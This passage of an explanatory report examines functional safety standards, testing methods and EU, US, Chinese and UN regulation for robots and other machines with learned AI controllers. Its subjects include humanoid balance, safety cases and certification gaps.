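| One channel, no checks | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | PL b |
| One channel, 90% coverage | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| Two channels, no checks | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
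| Two channels, 90% coverage | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |

In the last row, shared failures account for more than four fifths of the remaining rate. (ISO 13849 also sets conditions on the design, so a low rate alone doesn't earn a level.)

This arithmetic suits parts that wear out at random, but a learned policy's mistakes are what IEC 61508 calls systematic failures, which have a definite cause and disappear only when someone changes the design or the way the system is made or used. Two copies of the same network that receive the same image will make the same mistake, so $\beta$ is close to 100 percent and the second copy adds almost no protection. Engineers limit systematic failures in ordinary software by writing a detailed specification and checking the program against it. As ISO/IEC note, machine learning developers work less from a specification and more from data, so they have much less to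 check the program against.

Hourly failure rates are also hard to apply to balance because, as Prather and Keller point out, whether a humanoid stays up depends on what it is doing and what happens around it. Suppose it fails to recover from 1 in 20,000 pushes. If someone pushes it once an hour, it falls at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, in the range of PL a. If someone pushes it once every 720 hours, the rate is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, in the range of PL e. The controller is the same in both cases, so the success rate per push, given with the push's strength and direction, would be more useful to a buyer.

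### When every part works but the system misjudges the world

A car can fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun even when all its parts are working. ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers these cases, while ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Developers who use ISO 21448 classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and by whether the car handles them safely.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
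|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian uses a marked crossing in daylight | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera |
| Unknown | A carnival float blocks the road and the car stops, though nobody had tested this | The car overlooks pedestrians in a particular yellow coat |

Developers aim to make both hazardous groups acceptably small. For a known hazard, they can change the design or narrow the operating domain, then test again. They can't write tests for unknown hazards, so they look for them with simulator searches, varied road driving and monitoring after release. Once they find one, they can treat it like any other known hazard.

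Testers can't easily tell how much remains unknown. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, gives a rough prediction of how often something new will turn up. If testers drive for 10,000 hours and find 20 kinds of hazardous condition that each occurred only once, they should expect about 20 new kinds in the next 10,000 hours, or one every 500 hours. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, and it doesn't predict how severe the new hazards will be.

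Prather and Keller recommend a similar analysis for humanoids and say it is still uncommon in robotics. Carmakers have more guidance, including ISO's 2024 specification on AI in vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered a project for the first part of a new series on vehicle risks from AI errors.

### Three uses of AI

According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. The report's guidance distinguishes three ways AI can affect a safety function.

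AI can be part of a machine's safety function, as when a neural network detects people and triggers a robot's stop. The safety function then fails whenever the network misses a person. A safety function without AI can also protect people from a machine that AI controls. For example, a laser scanner and a fixed distance rule could stop a robot that runs a learned policy. The policy can then make mistakes without hurting anyone, as long as the scanner covers every dangerous mistake. Engineers can also use AI as a design tool, for example to write code for the stop controller. The finished safety function may contain no AI, and people can review the code in the usual way, but any defect they overlook will remain in the code.

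The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known set of adequate methods. A large VLA policy clearly isn't in Class I, and whether it belongs in Class II is a central question in the dispute over certifying learned components. Systems that keep learning in use are even harder to certify, because their behaviour gradually diverges from what developers tested.

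TR 5469 contains no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will add them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German listing for Part 1, describes requirements that developers are to apply to the same three uses, together with existing functional safety standards. The series is still in draft. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

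Ladkin (2024), a specialist in system safety, criticizes the report in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* for describing AI as a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin contrasts this with an experimental NASA F-15 on which a neural network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces. The network's output moved the aircraft, which changed what the sensors measured next. Ladkin acknowledges that prediction is only one of the outputs the report is meant to cover, so better wording might answer part of the objection. But a VLA policy works much more like the F-15's network than like a system that answers queries.

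### Why balancing robots fall between the robot standards

The new edition of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years to write. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) lists the main changes. The new edition states functional safety requirements that the old one only implied, and it incorporates the ISO/TS 15066 rules for robots working alongside people, including the contact limits discussed earlier. It also adds new classes of robot with matching test methods, and cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety.

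ISO 13482 covers service robots in homes and businesses, including their physical contact with people. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the revision that will replace the 2014 edition. The revision was in final draft by June 2026 and excludes industrial and medical uses.

Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fits a humanoid in a factory well. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industrial settings, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots.

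ISO 13482 covers humanoid robots in homes, but its rules don't fit them. The 2014 edition calls for designers to minimise the danger of falling and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. Prather and Keller object that those tests don't cover a machine that balances itself and changes its footing as it moves. Robot safety standards are generally written for robots with a fixed or stable base, so the usual safe state, with the joints locked and the power off, may make a humanoid fall over.

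ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the industrial part of this gap. It covers robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft under review. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a separate Part 2 will cover installing the robots for particular jobs. A humanoid that helps an older person out of bed will need other rules even after both parts are finished.

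### Missing test methods and China's new standards

A requirement that a robot stay upright is of little use without an agreed way to test it. When Prather and Keller's group reported in September 2025, no published standard test method was specifically for humanoids, and none could validate a safety function that depended on balance, so manufacturers had to devise their own ways to prove safety. The group also found that "stability" had several meanings, from a control system settling down to a robot not falling over. Two manufacturers could therefore both report a stable robot after measuring different things.

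Testers can borrow some existing methods. ASTM International has more than 20 for emergency response robots, many of which work regardless of how the robot moves. ISO 9283, which measures how accurately an arm reaches a position, needs more care because it assumes a fixed base, so a humanoid's swaying would be recorded as arm error. EUROBench, a five-year European project, produced tests of balance and whole-body handling, but none had become part of a standard.

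China has since moved faster than the international committees. Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) describes six recommended national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general requirements, perception, planning, motion control, handling objects, and a simulation platform for testing. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) gives some of the figures:

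| Capability | Requirement or recommendation |
|---|---|
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s |
| Stable walking speed on flat ground, without a load | Must be able to reach at least 1 m/s |
| Updates on the robot's own posture | At least 200 a second |
| Calculating whole-body motion | At most 20 milliseconds |
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85% success |

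These figures should make it easier to compare robots, but most of them measure capability, not safety. The speed limit does address safety, but a slow robot can still hurt someone badly by falling on them. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 66 kilograms and 163 centimetres tall. At 0.5 metres per second, such a robot has about 8 joules of kinetic energy. If it topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases more than 500 joules.

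Chinese standards bodies are working on some of the missing standards. Securities Times' *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* reports that they have begun to draft a series of standards on test methods for humanoids. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan with a target date of 2028.

China's industry ministry, MIIT, is asking for comments from 3 to 9 December on nine proposed projects for mandatory national standards, including one on the electrical safety of humanoid robots (*关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, list mechanical safety and ethical design among the other projects. The ministry is consulting on plans to write these standards, so manufacturers don't yet have requirements to test against.

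### A safety case for a warehouse robot

A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A good one also includes the best counterarguments its authors can find. Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm moves boxes in a warehouse closed to the public. Its policy is learned, but a laser scanner and a conventional controller stop it when someone comes too close. The robot is stable without power, so it avoids the main problem with humanoids, which can fall when their power is cut. ISO has a working draft of a standard for industrial mobile robots of this kind.

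The main claim is that the robot will not hit a worker hard enough to exceed the human contact limits. The supporting argument is that the robot always stops before it reaches anyone, whatever the policy commands. The speed and stopping time come from the earlier separation example, and the other details are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Counterargument | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone who approaches | 3,000 staged approaches, none missed | It scans a flat plane 20 cm above the floor, so it misses someone leaning out from a shelf | Add a sensor at arm height and repeat the approaches |
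| The robot stops within 0.4 seconds | Timed stops with the heaviest load and worn brakes | The test floor was dry | Test on wet floors, or keep the robot off them |
| The stop system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours | Calculation from component data | Both channels share a power supply | Separate the supplies and interrupt each one |
| The policy cannot override a stop | Trials in which the policy commands full speed during a stop | A software update could change the connection | Repeat the trials after every update |

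The safety case also shows that the trials are the weakest evidence. By the rule of three, 3,000 approaches without a miss support an upper bound of 1 miss in 1,000. If a worker steps into the robot's path once an hour, the trials alone can't rule out a missed person every 1,000 hours, which is 1,000 times the failure rate claimed for the stop system. The developer therefore needs other evidence as well, such as measurements showing that the scanner reliably detects dark clothing at the required distance. A regulator who looked only at the PL d rating could easily overlook this weakness.

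UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is built around a safety case. It focuses on vehicles that operate without human supervision, but its method also works for a warehouse robot. It lists topics that authors must consider in the case, which makes them less likely to overlook a hazard such as a wet floor, and it requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk or prescribe a particular sensor.

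UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking their claims after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators. For the warehouse robot, one indicator could be the number of stops that take longer than 0.4 seconds. A single slow stop would contradict the second claim in the table, even if nobody was hurt. The developer would then have to find the cause and revise the safety case.

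This freedom to choose the argument suits new technology, but it also lets a developer write a persuasive case for an unsafe machine. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft before one caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that the work had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. Independent assessors should therefore spend much of their time on counterarguments, including any that the developer left out.

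### Whether a learned component can carry a safety function

In the warehouse case, a conventional safeguard limits what the robot's learned policy can do. Some engineers think learned policies should always be limited this way. Others expect learned components to become reliable enough to provide the protection themselves.

The conservative case is mainly about evidence. Ladkin argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 don't handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical testing could in principle replace that analysis, but its use for safety-related software is controversial, and showing that a function meets PL d takes millions of hours of testing. The results may not apply once the network is retrained. Ladkin (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, mentions a Cambridge group that trained networks on the same data in different orders and got different behaviour.

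Ladkin's account of a fatal crash also supports keeping an independent safeguard. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds. Uber had disabled the automatic braking system that Volvo built into the car, and its own system braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. Volvo's system might not have prevented the death, but disabling it removed a second chance to stop.

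The case for learned safety functions is that conventional ones miss dangers too. A laser scanner can detect that something is 90 centimetres away, but it can't tell a child from a box or recognise that a pan is hot. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk. One day, an engineer might instead have to explain why they had not used AI that would have prevented an accident. Some of Kindermann's colleagues think that day will never come, while others think it has already come for simpler applications with fewer inputs.

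A possible compromise is to use the learned component but rely on it for only a small reduction in risk. For a protective function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 begins at a tenfold reduction in risk. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 10 dangerous situations takes only 29 independent trials without a miss, compared with about 3,000 for 1 in 1,000. A developer could realistically repeat the 29 trials after each update. The detector would add some protection against hazards that the scanner can't recognise, and the scanner would still have to meet its own required safety level. Kindermann reports that some people want only light regulation below SIL 1, but thinks developers should still have to manage their requirements and software versions and give solid proof that the concept works.

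The dispute arises partly because people have different machines in mind. Where a simple sensor can measure the danger and stopping is safe, as with the warehouse robot, there is little reason to make the learned component solely responsible for safety. A humanoid with a learned balance controller is a harder case, because the conventional fallback may be to kneel, and kneeling also requires balance. If the same learned controller has to manage the descent, it already performs a safety function, and developers should test it as one.

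## What the law requires and where it leaves gaps

A developer who uses a learned controller for a safety function may need approval from an outside body before selling the machine in the European Union. In the United States, no federal agency approves ordinary factory or household robots before sale. Most of the tests described in the preceding sections are voluntary in both places.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

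The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers powered machines with at least one moving part, which includes most robots. Other laws cover cars and aircraft.

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks much as ISO 12100 describes, including the risks of foreseeable misuse. If the machine's behaviour will evolve in use, the assessment must also cover the hazards that could foreseeably result. The manufacturer must then meet a list of health and safety requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark.

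Several of these requirements correspond to tests described earlier. A control fault, a foreseeable human error or a power cut must not lead to a hazardous situation, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. It must also record its software's safety-related decisions and keep the records for a year. The regulation specifies these outcomes but not how many faults to inject or trials to run.

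Harmonised standards, which the EU lists in its Official Journal, supply some of that detail. Authorities presume that a machine built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers can ignore the standard, but then they have to prove compliance another way. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until harmonised standards are available, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and should consider current scientific knowledge to avoid liability.

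Who checks the result depends on the product.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Machines on neither of the regulation's two lists, including most robots | The manufacturer |
| Listed products such as hand-loaded band saws and devices that detect people | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement and it follows them; otherwise an outside body |
| Safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" | Always an outside body |

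When a learned safety function is built into a robot, the compulsory outside assessment covers only that function. An assessor might therefore examine the network that detects people and stops the arm, but not the policy that moves the arm the rest of the time.

### Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving

A network that keeps learning after deployment is clearly self-evolving. Most developers freeze their networks after training, and it is less clear whether the term covers those. The testing company Intertek favours an interpretation based on what a system can do, not only on when it learns. Its *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (2025) says that pre-trained models may qualify if they adapt their behaviour during operation. Intertek sells compliance services, so a broad interpretation would bring it business.

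The narrow interpretation makes some sense, because a frozen network won't change after an assessor tests it. But a manufacturer could then avoid outside assessment by freezing the network, even though a frozen network can also fail to detect a child.

Official guidance hasn't settled this. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the software vendor IBF Solutions last updated in November 2026, reports that the European Commission has released four chapters of its own guide. The group writing the Commission's guide had not fully approved the material on AI safety functions by October. The finished guide won't be legally binding.

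Another gap concerns software updates. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the affected machine assessed again. But the definition covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A new control policy the manufacturer had planned to release would seem to fall outside it, even though retraining can change how often a robot makes dangerous mistakes.

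### How the July 2026 amendment changed the AI Act for machines

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI to, among other things, manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight, and make their systems accurate and robust. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as safety components in electricity and water supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

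Before the amendment, a robot with a high-risk AI component was due to come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

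This removes duplicate paperwork. The amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but nobody can check whether the new requirements provide it until the Commission writes them. Robots sold between January 2027 and August 2028 may have to meet only the general machinery rules.

The amendment also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risk, and the preamble excludes AI meant solely for automation or convenience. That seems to exclude a policy for doing housework. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, so a policy that controls a heavy robot arm could easily qualify.

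### One household humanoid under these rules

Suppose a company has built a humanoid robot that cooks and tidies, and wants to sell it in the EU in March 2027. A frozen vision-language-action (VLA) policy controls its arms, a learned controller keeps it upright, and another network detects people and slows the robot down.

The company might first argue that the robot isn't legally machinery. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them, and it doesn't define "household appliance". The law firm SKW Schwarz says that humanoids generally count as machinery. The manufacturer AiMOGA Robotics says its Mornine humanoid has obtained EU machinery certification, though under the old directive (Francis, 2025, *AiMOGA humanoid robot becomes first to achieve European certification*).

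If the robot is machinery, these are its obligations.

| Evaluation | Status in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment, including foreseeable misuse | Compulsory, by the manufacturer |
| Evidence that control faults and power cuts don't create a hazard | Compulsory, but the manufacturer chooses the tests |
| Outside assessment of the network that detects people | Compulsory if the network counts as self-evolving |
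| Outside assessment of the balance controller | Compulsory if it counts as self-evolving and has a safety function |
| Outside assessment of the policy that cooks | Not required if it has no safety function |
| Measurement of contact forces against the ISO limits | Voluntary |
| Benchmarks for unsafe successes or hazard recognition | Voluntary |

The requirement in the second row is difficult to meet for a robot that falls over without power. The regulation has a partial exception for requirements that cannot be met given the state of the art, but the machine must still come as close as it can. A humanoid that still falls might be legal if its manufacturer can show that nobody knows how to prevent the fall. To show this, the manufacturer would need results from power-cut tests like those described earlier and a comparison with the best alternatives.

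Stopping raises a similar problem. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to the actuators involved. But the regulation allows the actuators to stay powered for operational reasons if the machine monitors and maintains the stop, which probably suits a humanoid better.

### Cars, workplaces and homes in the United States

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so driverless cars don't need federal approval of their software before release. Regulators have more power after release. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving and must recall vehicles with safety defects. States can act too, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

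A proposed federal programme called AV STEP would go further. Participating manufacturers would have to share details of their simulations, intended driving conditions and oversight arrangements, according to Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) in *Embodied AI*. They consider it a promising model for other machines, but it is unclear which agency would run such a programme for robots.

The rules for robots are less extensive. Federal workplace law requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, but it has no standard specifically for robots. Companies that sell consumer products must report defects that could create a substantial risk of injury, but they don't have to report how many hours their robots work near people, so regulators can't calculate an injury rate. The humanoid in the example could be sold in the United States without any federally required test of how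 it moves around people.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also show that their simulators are credible, record safety data in each vehicle, and monitor and report the vehicles' performance after release. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

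The rules have few fixed pass marks. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods. That is sensible for a system that may face millions of different situations, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. It is also hard to prove that a system meets the "competent human driver" standard, because comparing death rates takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

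The UN regulations on automated driving systems don't cover driver assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, and they don't cover robots. They take effect in the United States only if its government adopts them into national law. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes them as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

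### Guidance for industrial control systems

The main recent government document on AI in factories, power stations and water plants is a set of advisory principles, published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries. The principles cover integrating AI into operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical processes, and call for human oversight and safeguards in case the AI fails. An operator could follow them by running an AI controller beside the existing one and comparing their commands before letting the AI move a valve. The principles are not a certification scheme, and a plant's legal duties still come from other laws.

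### The gaps that Perlo and colleagues find

Perlo and colleagues examined policy in the US, EU and UK against a broad list of risks from AI systems with physical bodies.

| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate harm, accidental harm |
| Informational | Privacy violations, misinformation |
| Economic | Job losses, inequality, concentration of power |
| Social | Bias, unclear accountability, lack of transparency and trust, unhealthy attachment to robots, wider changes to society |

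Researchers found that existing policy covers physical and informational risks best, and economic risks and wider social effects worst. Even for physical risks, most rules assume a particular type of machine. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company legally responsible while a car drives itself, but no comparable authorisation system exists for home care robots. EU drone rules make a remote pilot responsible for every flight, including autonomous ones, and authorities often rely on pilots' own declarations that a flight poses little threat to people nearby.

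For physical safety, Perlo and colleagues identify three main gaps. Most kinds of robot lack a suitable certification process, there are few reliable benchmarks, and the rules on monitoring after release are vague. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct a self-evolving machine "at all times", but it is unclear whether that means intervening in a movement or sending a software update.

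Some of their account of EU law needs correcting. They write that outside bodies test whether machines meet the Machinery Regulation, but the regulation lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves, so the certification gap is wider than they suggest. They also see a contradiction between keeping safety data for one year under that regulation and for at least six months under the AI Act, but keeping the data for a year would satisfy both.

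One proposal is that national bodies should require AI systems that act in the physical world to pass safety evaluations before public use. Each system would have a "model card" describing its training, its benchmark results, its safeguards and the places it was designed for. Governments could then restrict it to those places and audit its developer. Requirements would depend on risk, so a children's toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine. A national laboratory or private companies could do the testing. A stricter version would allow only systems with quantitative proof of safety.

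### The case against mandatory certification

Cost is one objection. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns, on behalf of European car suppliers, that excessive data retention would raise storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and create supply-chain bottlenecks. That warning is about vehicle records, but repeated testing of robots could be expensive too. If a regulator required 3,000 staged approaches after every monthly update, with the robot detecting the person each time, the tests would take 1,200 hours a year for one safety function, at two minutes per approach. Large companies could automate much of this, but a start-up might have to release fewer updates, including ones that fix dangerous faults.

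The tests may not be ready. Prather and Keller's study group found no published standard test method specifically for humanoids in 2025, and Perlo and colleagues doubt that existing consumer safety laboratories could evaluate these systems. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which suggests that legislators can set deadlines faster than committees can write standards. If a certificate relied on a poor test, developers would train their robots to pass it, and buyers might trust the robots too much.

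A third argument is that product liability already gives companies a reason to test, without a regulator having to choose the test in advance. The EU's revised liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, if a product is shown to be defective and the damage is typical of that defect, courts will presume that the defect caused the damage. Liability may also extend to component suppliers and the people who train the algorithms.

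Liability applies only after someone has been hurt, and the injured person normally has to show that the product was defective. That may be difficult if the robot kept no record of what its sensors detected. Liability rules also vary by country. Osborne Clarke notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not bind the UK, whose Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not address AI or software. Perlo and colleagues write that uncertainty about how courts will treat autonomous machines could discourage manufacturers from releasing useful ones.

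They also consider whether competition could make robots safer without new rules, if manufacturers made safety a selling point as Apple did with privacy. They doubt it would be enough, because companies also compete to release products quickly. Buyers also can't easily compare safety if each manufacturer chooses its own tests.

The objection that tests are immature applies most to certifying the general judgment of a robot's control policy, because nobody can yet list everything a household robot might encounter. It applies much less to emergency stops, contact forces and responses to a frozen camera, which testers can already measure. A regulator could make those tests compulsory first and require companies to report injuries and near misses while researchers develop the other tests.
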